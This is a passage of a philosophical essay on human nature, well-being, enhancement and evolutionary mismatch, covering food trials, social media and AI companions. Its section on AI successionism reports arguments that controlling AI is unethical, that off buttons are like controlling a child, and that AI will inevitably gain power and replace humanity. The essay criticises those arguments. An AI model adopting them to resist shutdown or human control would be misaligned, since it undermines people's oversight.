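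Some philosophers respond to problems like these by treating reason as the human nature that matters. Christine Korsgaard argues that people can't act without deciding whether their desires give them reasons, so nobody can opt out of this standard as the wolf opts out of the hunt. *Normative Perfectionism and the Kantian Tradition*, by David Brink, similarly explores a perfectionism that understands human nature as personality or agency. These views don't depend on a biological essence. But an alien that acted for reasons would share this nature, and our evolved taste for sweetness would not be part of it. The capacity to act for reasons would therefore be an odd basis for claiming that a peach is good for us because it fits *human* nature.

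### A massage and a toothache

The peach is a small, passive pleasure, and perfectionists find such pleasures particularly hard to explain. Hedonists and objective list theorists can say that a pleasant massage is good, and a toothache bad, simply because of how each feels. Perfectionists have to explain both by their relation to human capacities, and Fletcher argues in *A Painful End for Perfectionism?* that they can't. He prefers an objective list theory, and thinks perfectionism's main advantage over it was supposed to be explaining what the items on the list have in common.

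The simplest perfectionist explanation of why a massage is good for us is that it exercises our capacity to feel. This explanation would also make a toothache good for us, since a toothache exercises that capacity just as much.

Richard Kraut has suggested that when we feel pain, our senses are disordered. This fits phantom limb pain, which an amputee feels in a leg that is no longer there, but not the pain of a broken leg, which a healthy nervous system should produce. As Fletcher points out, if the two pains last equally long and feel the same, they are equally bad. Kraut might instead call the senses disordered whenever they produce something bad for us. But that would be circular, because the disorder was supposed to explain why pain is bad.

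Fletcher thinks Bradford's is the best perfectionist theory of pain. Bradford explains pain's badness by appeal to practical reason, the capacity to adopt and achieve goals. Nearly everyone has the general goal of feeling good. Someone with a toothache is failing to achieve it, so her practical reason is operating but producing the wrong result. Someone enjoying a massage or a peach is succeeding. The theory correctly implies that the toothache is bad and the massage is good, and it treats the phantom pain and the broken leg alike.

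More strangely, it implies that pleasure is bad for an ascetic who wants to feel bad, and that his guilt about that pleasure is good for him. Fletcher gives this case little weight because it is hard to imagine such a person's life. He gives more weight to creatures that feel pain but have no goal of feeling good, which may include newborn babies. A newborn can't yet adopt general goals, but colic is surely bad for it.

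Bradford's explanation also seems backwards for adults. A woman with a toothache wants the pain to stop because it hurts. If the pain were bad only because she had failed to avoid it, giving up the goal of avoiding it would help her as much as seeing a dentist.

Perfectionists could admit that pleasure is good for reasons that have nothing to do with developing our capacities. Bradford notes that Hurka does this, and she thinks that doing so gives up the theory's main advantage over a list of goods. It would damage the peach argument even more, because human nature would then not be what makes the pleasure of the peach good.

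She also raises what she calls the "deep problem", which is that perfectionists have no satisfying explanation of why developing the human essence is valuable. She ends by arguing that every theory of well-being faces a similar puzzle. That is true, since a hedonist can't give a further reason why pleasure is good. But some values are easier to accept without a further reason than others. Few people who are enjoying themselves wonder what is good about it, whereas a sensible person might ask what the rational wolf asks about his nature.

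In *Telic Perfectionism and the Badness of Pain*, Antti Kauppinen tries to meet these difficulties by replacing human nature with a person's "subjective nature", the capacities whose functioning defines who she is. These include her capacities for feeling as well as reasoning. He argues that pleasure and pain have a built-in direction, and that a person in pain does badly because her experience goes against its own aim, whatever other goals she has. This would cover the newborn, and it fits the earlier point that anyone who feels pleasure welcomes it. But the value now comes from the character of the experience, as the hedonist claimed, so a chalk-licker whose pleasure had the same built-in direction would be doing just as well.

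### The nature of one person

Daniel Haybron describes Angela, a diplomat who could keep working or retire in comfort. Working would make more use of her abilities, yet many people think she would be at least as well off in retirement. That judgement is hard to reconcile with a theory that measures her life by the exercise of human capacities. In an earlier defence of perfectionism, Kauppinen replied that her past achievements still count, and that our species may have a natural rhythm in which rest follows work. Bradford doubts that this helps, because such a rhythm would presumably also include a time for exercising the capacities for pain and sadness.

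Haybron himself holds, in *The Pursuit of Unhappiness*, that flourishing consists in fulfilling one's own individual nature. A central part of a person's nature is her emotional nature, meaning the ways of living in which she tends to be happy, given her temperament. Suppose a forester is calm and cheerful during weeks alone among the trees, but tense whenever she has to spend an evening in company. Humans are social animals, so she may count as deficient by the standard of the species. Haybron can say that her solitary life suits her and that she would be worse off if she forced herself to be more typical.

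This accounts for the forester better than the species-based theories do. It also explains why the rational wolf's question seems less pressing when he asks about his own temperament, since a life that frustrates it will leave him anxious or miserable. But Haybron's theory has a version of Kraut's problem. The forester also has stable tendencies to become tense and irritable, and nobody thinks she flourishes by fulfilling those. We can infer what will make her happy from her emotional nature, but to infer how she should live, we must also assume that happiness is good for her.

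The peach matters less on Haybron's view than on a hedonist's. Haybron thinks of happiness as a person's overall emotional condition, and a pleasure that leaves her mood unchanged hardly affects it. Whether the chalk-licker's pleasure could contribute to her flourishing would depend on whether the implant had changed her emotional nature or merely bypassed it.

According to the Mercatus Center's *Individualistic Perfectionism and Human Nature*, Douglas Den Uyl and Douglas Rasmussen hold that every flourishing human being must have certain goods and virtues, but that their weight in each life depends on the person's own nature and circumstances. On this view the forester needs some friendship, though perhaps much less than most people do. It seems reasonable to guess that nearly everyone needs some friendship, but their claim allows no exceptions. If someone did thrive without any friends,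 her being human would be a weak reason to say that she was missing something.

Facts about human nature would still be useful evidence even if they set no standard. People's tastes and temperaments overlap a great deal because similar evolved systems produce them, so what pleases most people is a good first guess at what will please a stranger. It makes sense for a host who knows nothing about her guest to offer him a ripe peach. But if he dislikes fruit, the fact that most humans enjoy it gives her no reason to think he would be better off eating it.

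## Do we have reason to keep human nature as it is?

Step 4 of the peach argument, that we have reason to keep our nature, follows easily from step 3. But step 3 has proved hard to defend, so step 4 needs independent support. Many philosophers who write about enhancement think that human nature can't provide any.

### A mixed bag

John Harris, who believes that we are morally obliged to enhance ourselves, points out that famines, floods and droughts are natural and disastrous. He concludes that what is natural is "morally inert". Frances Kamm gives the examples of arrogance, which is part of our nature and surely bad for us, and a degree of altruism that is beyond our nature but might be good for us. Groll and Lott count both philosophers as defenders of the Inert View, which holds that some parts of human nature are good for us and others are bad, and that we have to look at what a trait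 does to find out which it is.

Allen Buchanan applies this to hostility towards outsiders. Some evolutionary biologists think that selection left people with a bias against anyone they regard as "not one of us". If they are right, the bias is part of human nature in the statistical sense. Yet there might be fewer wars if we could reduce it. Misery and well-being are familiar reasons for reducing it, and it is hard to see how its being natural could be a reason to keep it.

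Buchanan agrees that our nature limits what we can do, and compares it to a canvas. A painter who has only one canvas must plan a picture that fits it. If she can get another, the size of the first is no reason to keep or replace it, and she has to consider what she could paint on each. Similarly, it would be easier to sharpen human eyesight than to give people the ability to fly, but this shows only how difficult each change would be. A different nature might even let us enjoy goods that we can't now.

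The comparison is incomplete because a painter who changes her canvas keeps her taste, while people who changed their nature might also change the values by which they judge the result. Buchanan's *Human nature and enhancement* (2008) considers a similar worry, raised by critics, that without human nature we would have no standard for judging what is good. Buchanan replies that we already judge human nature by a conception of the good, as when we deplore hostility to outsiders. This is a good answer for modest changes. But if the change were thorough, the people before and after it might disagree about whether it was an improvement, and Buchanan's reply doesn't give us a way to decide which of them to believe.

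Supporters of enhancement sometimes appeal to human nature too. In an interview that the blog Man Without Qualities reposted as *Cognitive Enhancement* (2012), Buchanan grants that striving to improve our capacities is in one sense part of human nature, since people developed writing, science and computers. But he calls such appeals "tricky" on either side of the debate. If the fact that a trait is natural is no reason to keep it, then the fact that we naturally strive to improve ourselves is no reason to pursue enhancement.

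### The birds of Chernobyl

Groll and Lott accept the Inert View for human nature in the statistical sense, but they argue that nobody can use that sense without already relying on human form. Buchanan's definition covers the traits of *mature* humans, so we need to know what maturity is. We can't define it by age, because a stunted animal can outlive its healthy relatives, or by how animals of that kind usually develop. The birds around Chernobyl have smaller brains than birds elsewhere, and it seems right to say that radiation stunted them. That would still be right if the radiation covered the whole earth and every bird had a small brain. To call an animal mature, we need some idea of how life is supposed to go for its kind, which is the idea behind Thompson's life forms.

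The definition also mentions education and training, which raise the same difficulty. Cutting out a child's tongue changes her capacity for speech but does not educate it, no matter how many children suffer the same injury.

Defects are not part of the human form, however common they are, and Groll and Lott count hostility to outsiders as a defect. Calling this hostility a bias implies that people judge outsiders wrongly, so it distorts human capacities rather than being a proper part of them.

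Groll and Lott argue that sunshine is good for a cactus and a mountain stream is good for a salmon because each helps the organism live as its kind lives. They infer that an organism's good consists in living well as a member of its kind. If so, whatever belongs to human form is part of our good, and we have a pro tanto reason not to destroy it.

Groll and Lott's discussion of outsiders depends heavily on the word "bias". Someone could describe the same tendency neutrally, as helping neighbours first and being wary of strangers, and wary foragers may well have lived longer. The idea of human form doesn't settle whether this wariness is part of the form or a distortion of it. Groll and Lott accept that their concept gives no practical guidance until someone supplies a specific account of the human form. But if we choose that account by deciding which traits are good for us, as Nussbaum does,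 the idea of human form gives us no further reason to keep those traits.

The link between living well as a member of one's kind and being well off is also open to doubt. Groll and Lott say that a zoo tiger benefits from the food its keepers give it but still loses something by not hunting, and they cite the common belief that idleness is bad for animals. The example is persuasive partly because we picture the tiger pacing its cage. As with the rational wolf, the tiger's nature may matter only because it explains what makes the animal miserable, which supporters of the Inert View can accept.

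Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't count against enhancement, and Groll and Lott think it gives enhancement modest support. A deer needs flexible skin to move quickly. Its skin is easy to pierce only as a side effect, and a deer with skin both flexible and tough would be better off. People could likewise lose their vulnerability to shingles without losing anything of value. Vulnerability to heartbreak is a harder case, because loving someone requires an openness that exposes us to loss. Removing that vulnerability would threaten part of our good, so we have some reason not to remove it, though other reasons might outweigh this one.

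Groll and Lott argue that radical enhancement cannot be defended as good for the person enhanced. In their view, a tiger could benefit from running at 150 miles an hour, because it would hunt better. But a tiger that could do philosophy would need such different capacities that it would no longer be a tiger, so the change could not be good for the tiger. They do allow that human form might change completely through many small improvements, as a ship may have every plank replaced over the years. But if one long-lived woman took all the small steps and each did her good, it is hard to see why the whole change could not be good for her. A sudden transformation might mean that she no longer existed, but she could ask whether she would survive it without a theory of human form.

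### Respect for the given

Michael Sandel, in *The Case against Perfection* (2007), objects mainly to the attitude behind enhancement. He thinks parents who select a child's height or musical talent treat the child as a project. Good parents, in his view, appreciate children as gifts, an attitude he describes with the theologian William F. May's phrase "openness to the unbidden". He also expects enhancement to weaken solidarity. People share the risks of illness partly because nobody knows who will be unlucky, and those who see their talents as luck have a reason to share what they earn. If talents became a matter of choice, the successful might feel they owed less to others.

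Sandel values openness to what is unbidden, but diseases such as smallpox are unbidden too. He approves of medicine because it lets a child's natural capacities flourish instead of overriding them. This requires a way to tell capacities from diseases other than whether they are given, since both are. In *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls* (2003), Leon Kass accepts that knowing something is a gift doesn't settle whether we should welcome it, improve it or fight it. His own case against enhancement rests partly on how people improve themselves. A runner who trains can understand how her efforts make her faster, whereas a drug just acts on her. This may be a good reason to prefer training, but it is a reason to value achievement rather than to keep human nature as it is, since training also changes what nature gave her.

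Kamm replies to Sandel that people can do permissible things from unattractive motives. A father's craving for control may be a fault in him, but it doesn't show that he wrongs his daughter by giving her a better memory.

Some critics also doubt that there is a fixed "given" to respect. Buchanan (2012), in *Better Than Human*, says that the human genome has always been unstable. Powell, in *Human nature and respect for the evolutionarily given*, argues that the facts about evolution and development that undermine fixed species natures equally undermine critiques of enhancement that assume a "given" biological potential. These objections don't apply to Sandel's prediction about solidarity, because it concerns how enhancement would affect people's willingness to help each other. But a defender of the Inert View can take that prediction as seriously as Sandel does.

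### Why haven't we evolved that way already?

Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg support enhancement in principle, but in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009) they recommend caution about altering evolved systems. Their rule is to ask why natural selection hasn't already produced a proposed improvement. If a drug would sharpen memory without drawbacks, for example, it is puzzling that our ancestors did not evolve sharper memories.

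There is sometimes a good explanation for why evolution hasn't already given us the improvement a drug offers. Conditions may have changed. The brain uses about a fifth of a resting body's energy, so a brain that used more could have been fatal to a forager in a lean year but would be harmless to someone with plenty of food. What we want may also differ from what selection favours, as it does when people use contraception. Or selection may have been unable to produce the improvement, because it works slowly and each small step has to be useful in itself. If none of these explanations fits, the drug probably has a hidden drawback. For instance, sharper memory might make it harder to get over a bad experience.

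This is sensible advice about a system that nobody fully understands. Buchanan warns against going further and treating evolution as a master engineer whose work we should hesitate to change. Selection does little to remove harms that strike after people have had their children, and it leaves a great deal of suffering in place. Bostrom and Sandberg's questions allow for much of this. The rule also protects some parts of our nature more than others. We know why selection favoured a strong appetite for sugar and how conditions have changed since, so the rule gives us less reason to avoid moderating that appetite than to avoid altering an immune system that still has infections to fight.

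The caution no longer applies once someone can explain why natural selection didn't produce the improvement and show that the change is safe. Until then, it gives us a reason to investigate because we care about what the change might damage, even if we don't value our nature for its own sake.

### Conserving what exists

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen offers a reason that could hold even if altering human nature proved safe. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), he argues that when something valuable exists, we have reason to keep it even if we could replace it with something somewhat better. He thinks people who would always make the exchange care about how much value there is in the world but not about the things that have it. Cohen also defends more personal attachments, such as his own to a pencil eraser he had used for decades and didn't want to replace with a better one.

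Applied to human nature, Cohen's view suggests that we might have reason to keep our sense of humour even if a designer could produce a better one. It gives us no reason to keep our hostility towards outsiders, because Cohen wants to conserve only what is valuable.

Bostrom and Toby Ord would suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. In *The Reversal Test* (2006) they propose a way to detect it. Suppose someone thinks that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall. If she thinks lowering it would also be bad, she is claiming that intelligence now happens to be at or near the best possible level, and she should explain why. If she can't, there is reason to suspect bias.

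They add a more elaborate test. In it, a chemical gets into the water supply and will make everyone less intelligent, so people undergo a gene therapy that exactly offsets the effect. Years later the chemical disappears, and the therapy will leave people more intelligent than before unless they deliberately lower their intelligence. Hardly anyone would think they should, which suggests that the extra intelligence itself isn't objectionable.

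A follower of Cohen can answer the simpler reversal test. A woman might refuse to exchange her husband for a kinder man or a less kind one because she loves him and would lose him either way, not because she thinks he has the ideal amount of kindness. The test works against people who claim that a change would make things worse, but Cohen can admit that it would make things better and still think there is a reason against it. The case of the chemical is harder for him to answer. He could say that the value of greater intelligence outweighs the reason to conserve, but then that reason may be too weak to decide many real cases.

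Human nature may also not be the sort of thing his argument protects. His clearest examples are particular things, such as a painting or a person, which replacement would destroy. Improving someone's memory doesn't destroy her, and enhancing a future child destroys nothing that now exists. Human nature is more like a language, which can die out without any speaker being harmed. Many people still regret the death of a language. If human nature is valuable in a similar way, we have some reason not to let it vanish altogether, though that reason has little bearing on whether any one person should change.

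### The human prejudice

Bernard Williams's essay *The Human Prejudice*, published in 2006 after his death, defends something like loyalty to human beings. Williams denies that humans matter to the universe, because the universe has no point of view from which anything could matter. But he thinks we can still care about human beings because they are human beings, as we do when we rescue a stranger without checking how rational or sensitive she is. Philosophers such as Peter Singer call this speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams replies that racists usually feel they need to give a further reason for their preference, while most people already accept "she's a human being" as a reason.

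Williams imagines benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who know our history and have concluded that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. In his example, some humans agree with the aliens on moral grounds. Williams thinks the proper question to ask these humans is which side they are on.

But people have asked the same question in defence of many bad causes. A white South African under apartheid might have put it to a neighbour who opposed the regime. Loyalty can't show that a group deserves to win, so Williams needs his claim that humanity differs from a race or a nation. He can add that no one judges from a neutral standpoint, since people who side with the aliens are also using human values. That is true, but impartial concern for suffering is one of those values, and people who take it seriously may feel inclined to side against their own species.

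Even if Williams's defence of human beings works, it doesn't extend to their present traits. A man who takes a drug to become less hostile to outsiders hasn't sided with the aliens. Williams gives us a reason to resist being removed, but this doesn't establish the claim in step 4 that we have reason to remain as we are.

### People who would welcome a successor

Some people who expect AI to surpass us take the aliens' side. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of speciesism for favouring humans over digital minds. People who want AI to inherit the world from us, even if we go extinct, are now often called successionists. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) opens at a New York symposium on the "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. When Brad Carson,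 a former congressman, said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, the organiser, Dan Faggella, told him most people in the room disagreed.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for work on how machines learn from reward, gives the best-known case for succession. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that nobody can make humanity act as one, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will in time gain resources and power. In *The future of AI*, a summary of one of his talks, he calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and urges people to embrace it with courage and pride.

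He also thinks that controlling AI could be wrong. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he told an audience in Toronto that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. In an article excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want an off button for a child who did the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he could accept AIs wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

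Part of this view is hard to dismiss. If an AI could understand, love and enjoy more than we can, its lack of human ancestors would be a poor reason to ignore its interests. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), a former successionist, still finds it compelling that nothing physically special about humans guarantees our superiority. The roboticist Hans Moravec, quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, called such machines "the children of our minds". Every generation leaves the world to successors it can't control, and most parents don't regard this as a tragedy.

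But parents don't expect their children to kill them, or to stop anyone else from having children. Sutton's claim of inevitability doesn't help either. Death is inevitable too, and that is no reason to welcome it early. People can also do the most about his first step, since governments have sometimes agreed to limit dangerous technologies.

The Inert View supports successionists less than they may think. It implies that being natural gives human traits no special standing, but not that the people who have those traits are dispensable. Someone whom an AI kills or drives from her home suffers a loss whether or not anything about human DNA is sacred.

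It also matters whether the successors would have experiences at all. The title of Faggella's interview with the astronomer Martin Rees, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, makes consciousness the condition. If AIs felt nothing, replacing us with them would leave a world in which nobody enjoyed anything, and a hedonist would have as much reason as anyone to oppose it. If they were conscious and far happier than we are, a hedonist who wants as much pleasure as possible in the universe might have to support them. Cohen and Williams could still object that we would be losing existing people whom we love, and that we don't owe the universe the best possible occupants.

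Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should prevent our extinction. They would consider an artificial successor only if a disaster, such as an incurable virus, brought humanity to the brink. The successor would preserve and pass on what was valuable in us. On this view, we can plan for a successor without wanting humanity to end, much as people write wills without wishing to die.

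Another way to resist successionism is to explain why people find it attractive. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the risks of AI are painful to think about, and that seeing our replacement as heroic or inevitable is a relief. That may be true of some successionists, but as with Marx's skin disease, it doesn't show that their arguments are bad.

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the term "AI successionism" obscures a larger group, who want humans to become digital beings rather than be replaced by unrelated machines. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for example, has said that we should merge with AI. Torres argues that biological humans would soon die out in a world run by such beings, because we would be useless to them and would use up resources they wanted. This is a reasonable fear about unequal power, but it is a prediction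 about how posthumans would behave. Someone can want to upload her own mind, or hope to coexist with posthumans, without wanting everyone to be replaced.

The most organised political reply is the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). According to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the declaration's backers include faith groups, labour unions, conservative media figures and progressive campaigners. The declaration's preamble describes a "race to replace" people in their jobs and relationships, and an "influential fringe" that advocates altering or replacing humanity itself. The signatories want humans to stay in control of AI. They would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support for doing it.

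The signatories want no AI system to have legal personhood, and they want developers not to design systems that would deserve it. The second demand is a shrewd answer to Sutton, because if nobody builds an AI with moral claims, people won't have to choose between enslaving it and giving way to it. But in making this demand, the signatories concede that such an AI is possible. If someone built one anyway, the ban on personhood would deny it a status it deserved, and the declaration contains no argument for doing so.

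The institute also commissioned a poll of 1,004 likely American voters, published as *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026). More than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI. The exact figures deserve some caution because the institute is campaigning on the issue and the poll asked people to choose between pairs of opposing statements. Public opinion does support the complaint that a few companies have no right to make this choice for everyone else, though it can't show that humans are more valuable than their possible successors.

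### Accepting, endorsing and working around our nature

Suppose a single treatment would prevent a person from ever feeling grief. Whether she should take it depends on which of three policies towards human nature she adopts.

If her policy is to accept every natural trait, she will refuse the change, but she will also have to keep any natural hostility to strangers. Only an unqualified respect for what is naturally given supports this policy, and neither Sandel nor Kass holds that view, since both would cure diseases. Williams's appeal to loyalty to humanity doesn't support it either, because people can change a great deal and still be loyal to humanity.

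She could instead treat her nature only as a practical constraint, as Buchanan's comparison of human nature to a canvas suggests. She would then ask what grief does, and whether she could lose it without losing her capacity for love. Bostrom and Sandberg's rule would give her reason to be cautious, because grief may be inseparable from attachments that our ancestors needed. If the treatment proved safe and left her love intact, she would have no further reason to keep her grief.

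Or she could reflect on her natural traits and endorse some but reject others. She might decide that grieving for her mother is part of loving her, and refuse the treatment even if it would make her happier. Groll and Lott's discussion of heartbreak gives her one reason to refuse. Cohen gives her another, because he allows her to keep something she values even when a slightly better replacement is available, while a purely practical approach would not. On Street's view, her considered attachment can be reason enough to refuse.

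This selective policy is the most defensible form of step 4, and it doesn't conflict with the Inert View. The woman keeps her grief because it is part of her love for her mother, and she would have the same reason to keep it if it had come from her upbringing. Likewise, if someone offered to replace her pleasure in ripe peaches with an equal pleasure in chalk, she could refuse because she is fond of peaches and of the summers she associates with them. A friend with no such attachment could accept the offer.

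## What happens to pleasure when technology changes our surroundings?

Someone who decides to keep her evolved pleasure in ripe peaches has to live with it among sweet shops, phones and chatbots. According to Step 5 of the peach argument, human nature and the goods that depend on it will last as technology changes. The mildest test of that prediction is to change only the world around the reward system.

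An unchanged reward system can still serve people worse than it once did. A pleasure may be worth less than before, perhaps because it fades quickly or no longer comes with the nourishment or company it once did. It may be as good as ever but take time away from better things. Or people may keep "wanting" something after they stop "liking" it.

### Turtles and giant eggs

A newly hatched sea turtle crawls towards the brightest part of the horizon. For millions of years this took it to the water, because at night the sky over the sea is usually brighter than the land behind the beach. On a beach lined with hotels, the lights lead it to a car park instead. This is a clear case of evolutionary mismatch, since a healthy turtle's normal behaviour harms it only because the lights are new.

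Biologists usually measure the harm from a mismatch in lost descendants. By that measure, diabetes that begins at sixty barely counts, because it harms the patient a great deal but hardly affects how many descendants they have. For the peach argument, though, a mismatch has to make someone's life go worse.

The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen produced mismatches on purpose. When he and his colleagues offered artificial eggs to nesting oystercatchers, a bird would leave its own egg and try to sit on one far too large for it. Herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. Biologists call these objects supernormal stimuli because they exaggerate a natural cue and attract an animal more than the real thing. An oystercatcher's preference for large eggs normally led it to sit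 on a healthy one. The preference had no upper limit, but this did no harm because eggs as large as the artificial ones never appeared in nests.

Much of modern life can be made to look like a supernormal stimulus, because stories about ancestral life are easy to invent. One can explain a dislike of crowds by saying that foragers lived in small bands, or a love of crowds by saying that they gathered for feasts. The evidence about turtles is better. Researchers can name the cue, change it alone and see whether the behaviour changes, as it does when hotels shield their lamps. They can show the harm without any theory about the past. They also know what beaches were like before electric light, whereas evidence about how early humans lived is patchy, and their conditions varied. A good case for mismatch must also explain the behaviour better than rival explanations do, such as low prices or social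 pressure.

### Eating more without enjoying it more

Food is the most familiar human example. Nutritionists call food ultra-processed if it is made mainly from cheap industrial ingredients and additives, like many breakfast cereals, sweets and mass-produced loaves. Some writers suspect companies of engineering these foods to be supernormal. Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, tested their effects on ten men and ten women who lived in a hospital research ward for four weeks. Each person spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. The researchers closely matched the meals they served on the two diets for calories, sugar, salt and fibre. They served about twice as much food as people needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked.

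People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one, and they gained 0.9 kilograms on the first and lost 0.9 kilograms on the second. Yet they did not clearly enjoy the ultra-processed meals more. Their pleasantness ratings differed by about 5 points out of 100, which could easily have been chance, and the diets didn't differ reliably in how satisfied people felt for the amount they ate. A trial of 20 people could miss a small difference in pleasure, but there is no sign that the extra calories brought much extra enjoyment.

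These eaters may even have had less pleasure in total from the ultra-processed diet. A later analysis of the same trial, *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, found that people on the unprocessed diet chose so much fruit and vegetables that their meals weighed 57 per cent more but had fewer calories. Since people also ate these meals more slowly, the meals took longer. If each minute of eating was about equally pleasant, then by Bentham's measure of intensity and duration, people got less pleasure from the diet that made them gain weight.

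People may eat more without enjoying it more because soft, calorie-dense food goes down before the body has registered it. This is a simpler explanation than "wanting" without "liking". In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) gave 41 Dutch adults two diets for 14 days each. Both were almost entirely ultra-processed, but one had textures that people eat more slowly. Participants liked the two equally, at about 70 points out of 100, and ate 369 fewer calories a day on the slower one. Their appetite before and after meals was much the same on both diets. *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake*, an 11-day trial, likewise found that people who ate less at slower meals didn't make up for it later.

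These results fit Tinbergen's pattern poorly. The oystercatcher was more strongly attracted to the giant egg, while the Dutch eaters showed no greater liking or appetite for the softer food, though they ate more of it. The softness seems to have weakened the signals that end a meal without increasing the desire to start one. This is still a plausible evolutionary mismatch, because the researchers changed mainly one feature of the food and people's intake changed with it. But ancestral foods such as honey and bone marrow were also soft and rich, so the novelty may be how abundant such foods are now.

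A trial by Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, provides some evidence about cravings. It assigned 55 overweight adults in England to eight weeks on a minimally processed diet and eight weeks on an ultra-processed one, both of which followed national advice on healthy eating. People lost 2.1 per cent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.1 per cent on the ultra-processed one. They rated the flavours of the minimally processed food lower, but their control over cravings improved about twice as much on that diet.

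The less tasty diet also produced less craving, so "liking" and "wanting" fell together. A hedonist would have to weigh less enjoyable meals against less time spent craving food. Twelve people dropped out of this trial, all during the minimally processed diet or the break after it, which suggests that some found the meals too dull or too much work to prepare.

The strongest hint of "wanting" comes from a small Virginia Tech trial described in SciTechDaily's *Ultra-Processed Foods May Be Rewiring Young Americans To Overeat*. Researchers fed 27 people aged 18 to 25 each kind of diet for two weeks, then offered them a buffet. Overall, the ultra-processed diet made no difference to how much they ate. Those aged 18 to 21 ate more after it, even when they weren't hungry, but this finding comes from only part of an already small group.

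Researchers dispute how long any of these effects would last. Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026), in *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake*, point out that people in the hospital trial ate about 25 fewer calories each successive day on the ultra-processed diet. They calculate that the gap between the diets would have closed within another two weeks. This is a bold projection from two weeks of data, and it does not account for a smaller, statistically uncertain decline on the unprocessed diet. The gap was still 459 calories in the second week. In the Dutch trial, the gap showed no sign of narrowing.

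Rutigliani and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that "processed" is the wrong label for whatever does the harm. They cite a three-week trial of 43 men that found no significant difference in calories between the two kinds of diet, and note that the diets in these trials differed in texture and other ways besides processing. Another review, *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, interprets the same small, short trials as together pointing to higher intake and weight. The reviews disagree less than they appear to. Some ultra-processed foods probably do lead people to overeat because they are soft and dense, but processed food doesn't have to be either.

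### A platform that its users would rather do without

Social media supplies approval, gossip and news of rivals, which all mattered a great deal to our ancestors. A stream of "likes" could be seen as an exaggerated form of social reward, much as a giant egg is an exaggerated stimulus for a nesting bird. The best experiments measure what happens when people stop using social media, which doesn't test that idea directly.

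In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economists Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The comparison included about 1,700 people. Those who deactivated gained about an hour a day and spent some of it with friends and family and some watching television alone. They knew less about the news. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

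Allcott and colleagues published a much bigger study in 2025, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. It covered nearly 20,000 Facebook users and more than 15,000 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. Some deactivated for six weeks, and the rest for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.06 standard deviations among those who left Facebook and by 0.04 among those who left Instagram.

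These gains are small, and they are averages measured during tense political seasons. Participants also knew whether they had left the platforms, so some may have reported what they thought they ought to feel. Social media does seem to take away some time with other people, but the experiments don't support the view that it ruins the typical adult's life.

In the 2018 study, the typical user wanted about 100 dollars to give up Facebook for four weeks, though giving it up made people slightly happier on average. After the experiment ended, those who had left used Facebook less than the others did. In a later experiment, *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use. These findings look more like "wanting" without "liking" than anything in the food trials. But people can sensibly pay for things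 that don't make them happier, such as news of an election or a cousin's new baby, so the price they put on Facebook doesn't prove that they are addicted.

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found another reason people stay. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), they asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, with real money at stake. If everyone else stayed on, users wanted an average of 59 dollars to leave TikTok and 47 dollars to leave Instagram. But they were willing to pay an average of 28 dollars to have everyone, including themselves, leave TikTok, and 10 dollars to have everyone leave Instagram.

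A student may therefore use TikTok every day and still wish that nobody had invented it. She stays because her friends are there and she would miss what they talk about, and they stay for the same reason. This can happen even if she isn't addicted and her reward system is working normally. The change in her surroundings harms her, but it isn't a mismatch in the turtle's sense, because a perfectly rational creature with no evolutionary history could fall into the same trap. The deactivation experiments may therefore understate the harm. They took individuals off a platform while most of their friends stayed, so they didn't measure the added benefit of having friends who had also left.

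### Company that is always available

Artificial companions are newer and less studied. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most had used general chatbots such as ChatGPT for this. In interviews for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions said that their companion was always available, demanded little effort and spared them the guilt of burdening other people. No friend can always be available and demand so little, so such a companion is a good candidate for a supernormal stimulus.

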